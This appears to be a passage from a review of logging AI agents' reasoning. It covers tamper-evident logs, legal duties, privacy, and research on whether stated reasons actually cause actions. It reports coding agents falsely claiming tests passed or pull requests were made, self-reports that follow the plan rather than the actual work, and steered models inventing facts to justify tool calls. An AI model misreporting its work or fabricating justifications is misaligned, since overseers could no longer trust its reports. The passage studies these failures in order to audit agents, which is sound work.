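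Nian and colleagues report that, over 1,000 consecutive calls through Aegis, interception added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. This includes extracting the text from the call, sending it to the checking service and back, classifying the risks and evaluating the policy. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of the calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. If the model takes five seconds to generate its output, the median delay adds about 0.17% to that time.

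They attribute the 8.3 milliseconds to checking "with tamper-evident records", but signing and storing the record do not appear in their list of what they timed. If that work was left out, the true delay is somewhat longer. Other systems suggest that hashing itself would add very little:

| System | What was timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* (2026), a gateway inside an operating system's kernel | The hash-chained log step | 0.73 microseconds |
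| *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), test version | A hash-chained log entry written to memory | 39 to 56 microseconds (medians for five models) |
| *Persona-Execution Separation*, working product | A log entry written to a database | 6.34 milliseconds (median of 20) |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks for a request with one tool call, on one laptop | About 174 microseconds (average of 5,000 runs) |

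The database write took more than a hundred times as long as the write to memory, so the choice of storage probably affects logging time far more than cryptography does. The systems and machines differ too much for a closer comparison, and none of these figures includes the time the model takes to write the reason.

Aegis's mistakes may be more noticeable than its delay. It stopped all 48 attacks prepared for the test, but wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). An operator that handles thousands of refunds a day would need someone to deal with such cases.

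### What the law and official guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act is the most explicit law on logging. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

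These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties would probably never apply to the refund agent, since deciding on a refund for a lamp is not a high-risk use, but they would apply to an agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness.

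The three articles concern events and do not mention reasoning. A tool call is clearly an event, and a good action log would probably satisfy the text, which does not require anyone to record what the agent wrote. One could still argue that writing a reason is also an event, or that some risks, such as an agent miscounting days, become visible only in the reason. Deployers have to keep only logs "under their control", which probably excludes reasoning that the model's provider never released.

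Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A reasoning log could help a deployer write that explanation, but the Act does not require the explanation to be in the agent's own words.

Chinese guidance also focuses on activity. China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 calls on operators to keep operational logs, including logs of system and user activities.

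International guidance on agents published in July 2026 does advise developers to log reasoning traces, together with inputs, tool calls and results. Its examples include how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. In the refund case, the rejected plans would include store credit, and the retrieved information would include the damage report. The guidance leaves it to deployers to protect the log against tampering. An operator can ignore this advice without breaking any law, and the guidance acknowledges that reasoning traces do not always accurately reflect what the model did. Google's published approach to agent security asks for intermediate reasoning steps only "where feasible".

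In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, as a list of problems that designers should solve. They don't want courts to treat software as a human agent. A human agent who is unsure of his authority checks with the person he works for. Desai and Riedl propose that an AI agent likewise explain its understanding of the task before it does anything irreversible.

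In their example, an urgent document must reach an office by nine the next morning, and the agent surprises the user by paying $150 for the most expensive courier. If the agent explained afterwards, the user would learn that it chose this service because the request was urgent and had no price limit, but the same explanation beforehand would have let the user set a limit. The chance to prevent a mistake is a stronger case for stating reasons before an action than any argument from record-keeping. But someone has to read the explanation in time, which won't happen if nobody opens the log until there is a complaint.

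Desai and Riedl recognise that frequent interruptions would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, and they treat when it should best explain itself as an open research question. They also caution that a model's stated rationale may not match how it reached its output, so they doubt that an explanation should imply liability. A retailer should therefore not expect the agent's sentence about the damage report to settle who is responsible for the refund.

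### Personal data and secrets

The refund agent read the customer's file before it paid. If she had mentioned there that she needed the lamp because of an eye disease, the agent might well have repeated this in its reasoning. The detail would then be stored in two places, perhaps with different access rights and deletion dates. Reasoning can also contain personal data that exists nowhere else, such as a guess that the customer is short of money. A coding agent might copy a password from a configuration file into its explanation of the next command.

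One remedy is to remove such details before storing the record. According to Help Net Security, Halo-record stores hashes of a call's arguments and a redacted summary, never the raw arguments. It finds what to redact by matching common patterns of secrets and personal data. That should catch a card number, which has a fixed format, but could miss a sentence about an eye disease.

Hashing has limits too. A hash of the agent's reason lets an auditor confirm that a text produced later is the original, but only if someone has kept the original. Short values are also easy to guess from their hashes. If order numbers have four digits, anyone with the hash can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to each value before hashing it and keep that number secret.

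Redacting the log before storing it makes it weaker evidence, because the chain then protects only the edited version. An auditor who finds "refunded because of [removed]" cannot tell whether the software removed a diagnosis or the actual reason for the decision. The retailer could instead seal the original, restrict access to it and give most reviewers a redacted copy. That preserves the evidence, but the sensitive text remains in storage, where an intruder might find it.

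Erasure seems to conflict more directly with a hash chain. EU data protection law lets people have their personal data deleted in many circumstances, but deleting the text of record 1 would break the chain there. The retailer can avoid this by hashing the reason together with a secret random number, putting only the hash in the chain, and storing the text and the number elsewhere. It can then delete both on request without breaking the chain. The log will still show that a reason existed before the refund, but nobody will be able to find out what it was. If the software hashes each sentence separately, the retailer can delete the one about the eye disease and keep the one about the delivery date.

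The operator has to judge how long to keep the reasons. Data protection law requires operators not to keep personal data longer than they need it, and the AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless that law provides otherwise. The right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how an operator collects, keeps and redacts evidence, which seems right but leaves the operator to choose the periods. For routine refunds, the retailer might delete the reasons once the usual period for complaints has passed and keep the action log for longer. It would have to suspend deletion as soon as a dispute began.

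Encrypted reasoning makes all of this harder. If the retailer stores Claude's thinking blocks, they may include the eye disease, but the retailer cannot search the text, redact it or show it to the customer. It can only keep or delete each block whole. For accounts under Anthropic's stricter check, redacting or otherwise changing an earlier message also causes an error when the operator sends the conversation back. The operator can avoid the error by dropping the affected thinking blocks, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning.

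## Is the logged reasoning the real reason for the action?

The refund agent wrote that it was paying because the lamp had arrived damaged. A well-protected log can establish that the agent wrote this before the refund, but the agent may still have paid for some other reason. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the action, and it has three parts:

- The action matches the stated decision. If the agent writes "I will refund in full", it refunds the full $84.
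- The decision follows from the stated reasoning. If the agent writes that the 30 days have passed and that no exception applies, it refuses.
- The reasoning produced the decision. The agent did not settle on the refund first and then look for a justification.

An auditor can use the log to check whether the agent's reasoning, decision and action are consistent, but finding out whether the reasoning produced the decision requires an experiment on the model.

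### Does the agent do what it says it will do?

Agents rarely depart from a decision they have just stated. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), four copies of the same language model played Texas Hold'em poker against each other. Some players had to reason about their hand, write a line such as "DECISION: call" and then give their action in a fixed format. The line and the action differed in 0.7% of decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% by DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. DeepSeek-Reasoner left the line out of 38% of its responses, so its figure is less certain.

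Wang also used software to try to extract the decision from the players' prose by looking for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call". By that measure, Haiku contradicted itself 26.4% of the time and Flash-Lite 22.0%. But the software took the last such phrase, which was often the wrong one. A player might decide to raise and then remark that with a weaker hand it would be best to call. The software found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses.

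A retailer that searched its agent's free text for contradictions in this way would mostly find its own software's mistakes. It would do better to have the agent state its decision in a labelled line or a separate field.

The low mismatch rate is a modest result, since the model only has to repeat a word it has just written. The rate also depends on the software carrying out what the model writes. In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, where the software picked the action at random according to the model's probabilities, stated reasons contradicted the action far more often.

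### Does the decision follow from the stated reasoning?

The link between reasoning and decision is weaker. In a second experiment, Wang's players had to write down four things before acting: their equity, the pot odds, a rule and their decision. Equity is the player's estimated chance of winning. Pot odds are the price of staying in, as a share of the pot after the player has paid:

pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

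The prompt's rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and call otherwise.

In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, as when a player must add 10 chips to a pot of 50 to stay in. It correctly restated the rule, which put the threshold for a raise at 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Its equity estimate was well above that, but it called. Its stated reason was that the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents" did not justify a raise.

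Wang compared the players' decisions with those that the same rule gives when a simulation supplies the equity. Haiku differed from this reference in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and for 653 of those it had written all four lines legibly. They fall into three groups of similar size:

| Source of the error | Share of Haiku's 653 errors | Share of DeepSeek-Reasoner's 466 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
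| Decision contradicts the player's own rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku broke its own rule in 218 decisions and was too cautious in all but one of them, whereas poor arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and leave out any caveats, the share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. The count of 218 may be slightly low, because Wang checked only decisions that differed from the reference and would have missed any in which a bad estimate and a broken rule cancelled each other out.

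Wang calls these decisions invalid inferences, though in the example Haiku's output gave a reason for departing from the rule, and its caution may have been sound play, since the rule is crude. Such an entry is useful to an auditor. Suppose the refund agent had written: "No damage report on file, so the rule says refuse. She has been a customer for years, so I will refund." The decision would not follow from the rule, but an auditor could see both the violation and the apparent motive. A log is more misleading when its reasoning is flawless but played no part in the decision.

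### Reading a decision before the reasoning starts

If a model has already decided before it writes anything, its reasoning can only justify the decision. Researchers look for early decisions with linear probes. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers, for instance whether the model will call a tool:

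ŷ = σ(w · x)

Here x is the model's activations at one layer and one position in the text, w is a set of weights the researchers fit on examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen case with a tool call a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

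Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied probes to two small open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL, in which the model must decide whether to call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The probes became less accurate early in the reasoning and then almost perfect by its end. The predictions before the reasoning and at its end agreed in more than 80% of cases.

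A probe only shows that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also used steering, in which researchers change the activations while the model runs. They averaged the activations over cases with a tool call (μ₊) and over cases without one (μ₋), and took the difference as a direction:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

They then added a multiple of v to the model's activations h:

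h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. At the strongest setting, this reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases with reasoning switched on, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of the push. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%.) A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

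In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play music. With steering, it still noted that the request was about playing music, not the volume, but it used the volume tool as if it were a play command and set the volume to 100.

Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the steered responses and sorted them into six categories. Across both steered models and both sets of requests, the judges agreed on the category for 161 responses in which steering made a model call a tool it would not otherwise have called. In 156 of them, the model excused the call by inventing facts to support it or by acknowledging an obstacle and dismissing it on weak grounds. When steering stopped a call, the judges agreed on 88 responses and found such excuses in only four.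 The models instead hedged, wavered or argued against the call. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B wrote at length about the user not having named the state and then asked for more details.

These cases show that a model can write a plausible justification for a decision without mentioning its main cause. In a log, the Baby Shark reasoning would look like a clumsy interpretation of the request, and a reader couldn't tell that someone had altered the model's activations.

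These results do not prove that models usually decide before they reason. The early prediction and the final one disagreed in up to a fifth of cases, so an early leaning can change. The decision may also be easy to predict from the request alone. Some requests come with no tools, so the model will obviously not call one.

The steering results are also weaker evidence of an early decision than they seem. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its response, including its reasoning. On When2Call, the strongest setting stopped 49% of Qwen3-4B's tool calls when the model reasoned but only 18% when it answered directly. Steering toward tool calls produced unwanted calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the reasoning had no effect on the action, we would expect steering to work about as well without it. The difference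 may arise only because reasoning makes the response longer, so the vector is added at more tokens. But steering may also have changed the reasoning, which then changed the action.

A probe is also not a reliable guide to what the model will do. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared whether a model needed a tool with whether it called one, using two Qwen3 models and two Llama models from 2024. It counted a tool as necessary if the model, working without it, got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts. Need and behaviour disagreed for 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. This strict definition of need probably inflates the mismatch, because a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing the tool.

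Probes of the model's activations could often detect both whether a tool was needed and whether the model would call one. But the directions for these two signals were nearly perpendicular in the late layers, just before the model starts its response, so the signal for need was a poor guide to whether the model would act. Cheng and colleagues trace most of the mismatch between need and action to the step from recognising the need to acting on it. A model's activations, like its text, may therefore not show an auditor what led to the action.

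### A decision that forms during the reasoning

The same method can also show that a model has not yet decided before it reasons. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning, as it followed a group conversation and chose whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation, so the activations added little information beyond the text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

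The AUROC rose late and was still between 0.64 and 0.68 three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. These low figures are more informative than the high one at the end, when the model may have already written down its conclusion and the probe may just be reading it back. A probe might miss a decision that the model encodes in a complicated way. But when Mendi and Bent trained another version of Qwen3-8B to give its decision immediately, the probe reached 0.997 before the model had written anything, so an early decision was easy to detect when there was one.

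The result depends somewhat on the type of conversation. Most of the probe experiments used short, reconstructed conversations. In full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest signal before the reasoning, beyond what could be inferred from the text alone, but it was much weaker than the signal after the reasoning.

Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B speaks up in almost every case, and disrupting the usual format is enough to make it more likely to speak up. When Mendi and Bent allowed for this, the first half of the reasoning still had a modest but statistically reliable effect, moving decisions towards the ones the model made after reasoning in full. Experiments that only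 cut the reasoning off can therefore exaggerate how much a model depends on what it wrote.

### Exchanging one piece of reasoning for another

A more direct test is to give the model reasoning that points to a different action. If the model ignores it, the reasoning had little effect on the action. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this with an agent that manages files. The agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive and leave locked files alone. It saw at the start which files were locked. Later messages showed that a file's lock had been switched, but not its new state. If a file started unlocked and its lock was switched once, the agent had to work out that the file was now locked. The full history stayed in the prompt, so the agent always had the information it needed.

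Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke a lock in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each command, the rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

Mouseli and Moayedi then took 400 saved prompts per model and varied what came before the command. The table gives the share of attempts that broke a lock. The rates are higher than in the full runs because the prompts come from later points in an episode and the software always took the most probable command.

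| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| Accurate table of all locks and locations | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

The dots rule out that the model simply benefits from more text. More surprisingly, models given the correct answer in the table of locks still often moved a file that it listed as locked. The reasoning must therefore do more than keep track of the locks. It also seems to connect a known fact with what the rules allow.

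Mouseli and Moayedi found that models acted on the reasoning text they were given, even when the prompt contradicted it. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, had each model reason about both versions, and then swapped the two texts. With its reasoning for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With its reasoning for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it was unlocked (45). Qwen3.5-9B went from 0 to 41 of 104 pairs. When they kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the outcome changed in at most two pairs for each model.

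The two models differed when the lock had been switched once before the decision. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, and the number of pairs in which it moved the locked file rose from 4 to 39 of 122. For Qwen3.5-9B, the number hardly changed, from 7 to 12 of 303. That model rarely moved the file even when its own reasoning was about an unlocked one, so a swap could change less of its behaviour.

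In a further test, Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about the lock in the model's reasoning, and this altered the move in just one pair. The action apparently followed the conclusion and plan in the text, and the stated fact made little difference once the conclusion was there. In the refund case, the equivalent would be to change "there is a damage report" to "there is no damage report" but leave "so I will refund in full". The agent would probably still refund. This fits the poker results, in which players nearly always carried out their stated decision but did not always base it on their stated reasons.

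Old reasoning can also cause an agent to make mistakes. In another test, an earlier note correctly listed a file as unlocked, and then a switch locked it. When Qwen3-8B did not reason again, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if it could see its notes and in 10 if it could not. An agent that reasons once and then makes several calls may therefore act on a reason that no longer holds. The models responded more to the change when they reasoned again, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 cases.

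### Reasoning before or after a driving decision

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found an even stronger effect in a driving model they built on Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 language model. The model is given a view of the road, writes its reasoning and then chooses a direction. Its F1 score, which combines how often its choices are right with how many of the right choices it finds, was 72.14%. The score fell to 11.84% when they replaced the reasoning with a fixed text that did not match the scene, and to 16.80% when they kept the model's description of the scene and reversed only the direction words.

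The same model also plots a path to a target, and there the wrong reasoning did much less damage. The average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the mismatched text and to 1.88 with the reversed directions. Lin and colleagues call the two results comparable, but their figures suggest otherwise. They also measured how much the reasoning r raises the probability of the correct decision d, compared with meaningless padding r̃ of the same length:

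c = log p(d | v, p, r) − log p(d | v, p, r̃)

Here v is the image and p is the prompt. The average was 1.81 for directions and 0.09 for paths. With natural logarithms, this means the reasoning made the correct direction about six times as probable as the padding did, but the correct path only about 9% more probable. A written "turn left" almost completely determines the direction, whereas the model still has to get a path's coordinates from the image. The same model's actions can therefore depend on the text more in one task than in another.

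Lin and colleagues then trained a version that decides first and explains afterwards. It scored 74.50% on directions, slightly better than the version that reasons first (72.14%) and one that gives no reasoning (73.49%). They stress that this is not a pure test of cause, because the versions differ in both training and output order. But a developer who chose the best-scoring version would be logging explanations that cannot have influenced the decisions.

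### What training does to the stated reasons

How much a model's actions depend on its reasoning can change during training. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason before acting in household tasks, science experiments and tool use. At several points during training, they had each model choose an action both with reasoning and directly from the prompt. Both kinds of action improved in parallel. Those chosen with reasoning remained better, but not by a growing margin, and the models increasingly chose the same action either way.

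Liu and colleagues also gave the models reasoning that supported a different action. Later in training, the models more often ignored this reasoning and kept to the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone. The reasoning came from another situation, which could be a sensible reason to ignore it but does not explain why the models did so more often as training went on. Mouseli and Moayedi's swapped texts were easier to act on because they fitted the agent's situation except for one fact.

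Liu and colleagues suspect that the length of the prompt is the cause. An agent's prompt contains its instructions, its earlier actions and their results, which often make the next action obvious. Nearly 80% of the models' attention during the action went to the prompt, and the learning signal for the action is distributed largely in proportion to attention. Training on correct actions may therefore teach the models to choose actions directly from the prompt. In tests with short prompts, such as mathematics and medical questions, agreement between the two kinds of answer did not rise much.

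To remedy this, they then trained the model on only the reasoning, without the final action, for 30% of the training examples. Qwen3-8B's score on the household tasks rose from 0.55 to 0.63, and its tendency to ignore conflicting reasoning stopped growing. Developers may therefore have some control over how much their agents depend on the written reasoning, though few operators can train their own model.

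Training can also make reasons look better without making them more faithful. In Mendi and Bent's conversations, each opportunity to speak has a label for its type, such as correcting an error or defining a term. The type that the model named in its reasoning matched the label in 37.8% of cases before training. The share rose to 42.5% when they rewarded correct decisions, and to 47.4% when they added a bonus for relying on the reasoning:

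reward = (1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here dep is 1 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision, and 0 otherwise. Training with this bonus did not increase the model's measured dependence on its reasoning. Mendi and Bent think the bonus mainly rewarded sensitivity to the missing format, the same effect their filler test had exposed. They also found that changing the random start of training could affect the results more than changing the reward did.

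A better match with the labels means that the model more often gives the right kind of reason for speaking. It may still have spoken for another reason, and Mendi and Bent warn against treating the increase as a gain in faithfulness. An agent trained this way would produce a more convincing log, and an auditor would be less likely to notice when the logged reasons were wrong.

### Why the experiments disagree

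Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Reasoning matters most when the action requires work that the model cannot do in a single step.

| Task | How the model does without reasoning | Effect of different reasoning on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Moving files whose locks change (Mouseli and Moayedi) | Much worse | Large, except for Qwen3.5-9B after a switch |
| Deciding whether to speak (Mendi and Bent) | Very badly; it speaks almost every time | Modest |
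| Household tasks (Liu and colleagues) | Somewhat worse | Declines during training |
| Choosing a driving direction (Lin and colleagues) | Slightly better | Very large |
| Plotting a driving path (Lin and colleagues) | About the same | Small |

The file agent has to combine several events and apply a rule, and it does badly unless it writes out these steps. Whether to call a tool is often clear from the request and the list of tools, which may explain why Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict that decision before the reasoning began. In a long household task, the history may leave only one sensible next step.

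The choice of a driving direction does not fit this pattern. The model could choose well without reasoning, yet wrong reasoning made it choose badly. So even in a simple case, the reasoning may have determined the action, and an investigator can't rule this out by showing that the model could manage without it.

Reasoning can also influence an action that the model already favoured. A model may lean towards an action as soon as it reads the prompt, write reasoning that supports it, and then act on that reasoning. A probe would detect the early leaning, and swapping the reasoning would change the action. The reasoning would be a real cause of the action but would not mention what had biased it. For example, the customer's threat might make the refund agent lean towards paying, and the agent might then look for an exception, find the damage report and pay on that ground. Its log entry would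 accurately give the damage as the ground for the refund but leave out the threat's influence.

All of these results come from fairly small or inexpensive models, and mostly from artificial tasks. Outsiders cannot easily repeat them on leading commercial models, because probes and steering require access to the model's activations. Replacing a model's native reasoning requires that the model accept edited text, and providers that encrypt the reasoning prevent this. Larger models may depend less on written reasoning for a given task because they can do more in a single step, but none of these experiments tests that.

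### What a log entry can prove

An intact entry proves that the agent wrote a certain text before the call. If the entry states a decision, the agent very probably carried out that decision. An auditor can also check whether the decision follows from the stated grounds and whether those grounds are true. For example, an auditor can easily compare the refund agent's claim about a damage report with the file the agent had just read. This check is worth making every time, because the steered models often justified their calls with invented facts.

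The entry does not prove that the agent would have refused without the damage report. How strong the entry is as evidence depends on the action. The agent's first call looked up the order, which almost any agent would do with a refund request, so a reason for that call explains little. To issue the refund, the agent had to count 41 days, notice that the limit had passed and apply an exception, so written reasoning is more likely to have contributed to that decision.

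But giving in to a threat requires no such work. An agent could lean towards paying as soon as it read the customer's message, and its reasoning might then cover only the days and the damage. If the log does not mention the threat, that is therefore only weak evidence that the threat had no effect. If the agent had written that it was paying to avoid a bad review, the retailer would have much better reason to investigate, though this would not prove why the agent paid.

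The experiments tested reasoning that models wrote before giving any part of their action. A model fills in a reason field later, after any native reasoning and after choosing the tool. The swaps suggest that an action can depend heavily on the earlier reasoning, but they don't show that it depends on a short restatement inside the call.

The retailer can test the stated reason without access to the model's internals. It can rerun the case in a copy of the system with and without the damage report, repeating each version many times because the agent's output varies. If the agent usually pays in both versions, the damage report did not make the difference. If it pays only when the report is there, the stated reason is much more credible. The retailer can then remove the threat and see whether the agent still pays. These tests show how the agent tends to behave in such cases, but they cannot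 establish what happened on 14 May. They also require the same model version, instructions and inputs as the original case, so the retailer has to keep a record of all three.

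## What does the log add when someone must explain an action afterwards?

Rerunning a case takes time and a working copy of the system, so an investigator will usually start with the records of the original run. Without a reasoning log, the retailer would still have the agent's self-report and the action log. The reasoning log is useful to the extent that an investigator can learn things from it that the other two don't show.

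### What the self-report leaves out

The agent's self-report is often the only record anyone reads, and it covers little of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' closing messages with the action logs in a public collection of 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, in which developers used agents on their own projects. Most of the sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

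A language model broke each closing message into separate claims, such as "I fixed the login test". Software rules and a second use of the model then matched each claim to at most one tool call. Omission is the share of calls that no claim matched:

omission = 1 − (calls matched by a claim / all calls)

In the refund example, the agent made three calls and told the customer only about the refund, so omission is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Omission averaged 0.906 in the 5,115 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could score, so the closing messages mentioned 9.4% of the calls on average.

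This mostly measures how short the messages are. The median session had 59 calls, and the median message made four claims. Each claim could match only one call, so four claims could cover at most 7% of a 59-call log. For example, "I updated all twelve configuration files" would count as mentioning only one call.

A short message can also score low on their other measure, recoverability, even when it is entirely accurate. They gave a model only the closing message and had it list the kinds of action the message implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored the list against the log with F1, which rewards both accuracy and coverage. The average was 0.202 and the median 0.143. A list of four correct actions, compared with a log of 59, scores only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.127.

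Short messages are still a problem for an investigator, because they may leave out the action that matters. About 0.3% of the calls in the collection looked like irreversible commands, such as forced deletions, and a developer who reads only the closing message may never learn of them. An unusually thin message is also a weak warning sign, because omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The paper's abstract describes this as no difference.

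Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their method failed. They checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with only 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, while they accepted 36%. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall finding that the log failed to support 35.3% of claims.

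In one of the cases checked, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, an agent said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its log contained no such call. An action log is enough to show that both claims were false. A reasoning log might also show whether the first agent believed it had run the tests or knew it hadn't, and a developer would fix those two faults differently.

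### Reports that follow the plan

Closing messages may also describe what an agent planned, not what it did. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, ignoring any steps in between. They defined:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

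repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it and then reads it again, but reports that it completed all three planned steps. Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The report matches all of the plan but only two-thirds of the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3, also 0.33. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

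The median repair value in 2,327 sessions was zero, so the reports were not generally skewed towards the plan. But repair rose by about 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when an agent abandons it.

The formula itself produces part of this pattern. If the log contains every planned step in order, it also contains any steps the report shares with the plan, so repair can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan. The result for the sessions with the greatest divergence is more informative, because nothing requires a report to resemble a plan that the agent dropped.

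Reasoning written before each call has an advantage here because the agent cannot adjust it to fit how the run ended. If the refund agent had planned to offer store credit and then changed its plan, its entries would show both plans in order.

But often nobody has kept such entries. Only 670 of the sessions (11.5%) contained any of the agent's thinking text, and the median passage was 40 characters long, or about seven words. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think these passages are probably summaries. They also looked for agent runs outside programming, but rejected one collection because it recorded only actions and screen coordinates, not the agent's words.

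### What the action log can settle alone

An action log can help show whether an action was justified, even without a record of the agent's reasoning. *From Evidence to Action* introduces SafeActBench, a set of 656 test cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In most of them, software checks whether an agent obtained the necessary evidence before it took a consequential action. The software reads only the task, the tool calls, their results and the final state of the system, and no language model judges the outcome.

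Each action a has a set of requirements R(a). The action is supported if the agent had established every one of them beforehand:

Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a

The evidence must be about the same object as the action. If an agent is about to refund charge C2 but has looked up only charge C1, the check fails even if both charges are for $49.99. The agent might make the correct refund and still fail the check, because nothing it had seen justified that refund.

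The test covered ten combinations of model and agent software, with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In cases that called for a single action, between 37.0% and 66.9% of the agents' attempts to act came before they had all the evidence. Once they had it, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time. The agents' main weakness was therefore acting too soon, which an auditor could detect without reading their reasoning.

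The retailer could apply the same check to refunds. In the lamp case, the agent looked up the delivery date and read the damage report for the right order before it paid, so the action passes. But the retailer has to write out the requirements in advance. SafeActBench's designers did so for every case, whereas a business will meet cases that its rules don't cover. And as *From Evidence to Action* acknowledges, the log shows what information was available to the agent, not what it relied on.

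In an experiment in the same work, the researchers made a decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases. Three agents, built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models, acted less often than before but still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, the log includes a call to the tool that should have supplied the record, but this doesn't establish that the agent had noticed the record was missing before it acted. If the agent did notice, the log doesn't show whether it assumed the record would have been favourable or thought it unimportant.

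More surprisingly, the agents acted less often when the person making the request claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The number of runs with an action fell from 23 to 6 of 43 for DeepSeek, from 20 to 10 for GLM and from 23 to 6 for Qwen. Perhaps the claim drew their attention to the missing record, or perhaps they distrusted an assurance they couldn't verify. The action logs fit both explanations equally well. Even a few sentences of reasoning would give an investigator something to test, though the agent might have acted on something it didn't write down.

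### Which record did the agent mean?

A stated reason usually refers to something the agent has read. The refund agent cited "a damage report", and if the customer's file held one for the lamp and another for a vase, an auditor would need to know which one the agent meant. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using agents that handled payments at a simulated bank. Before each call, the agents were supposed to write a short account of the action and list the inputs they based it on, using labels such as "in-3".

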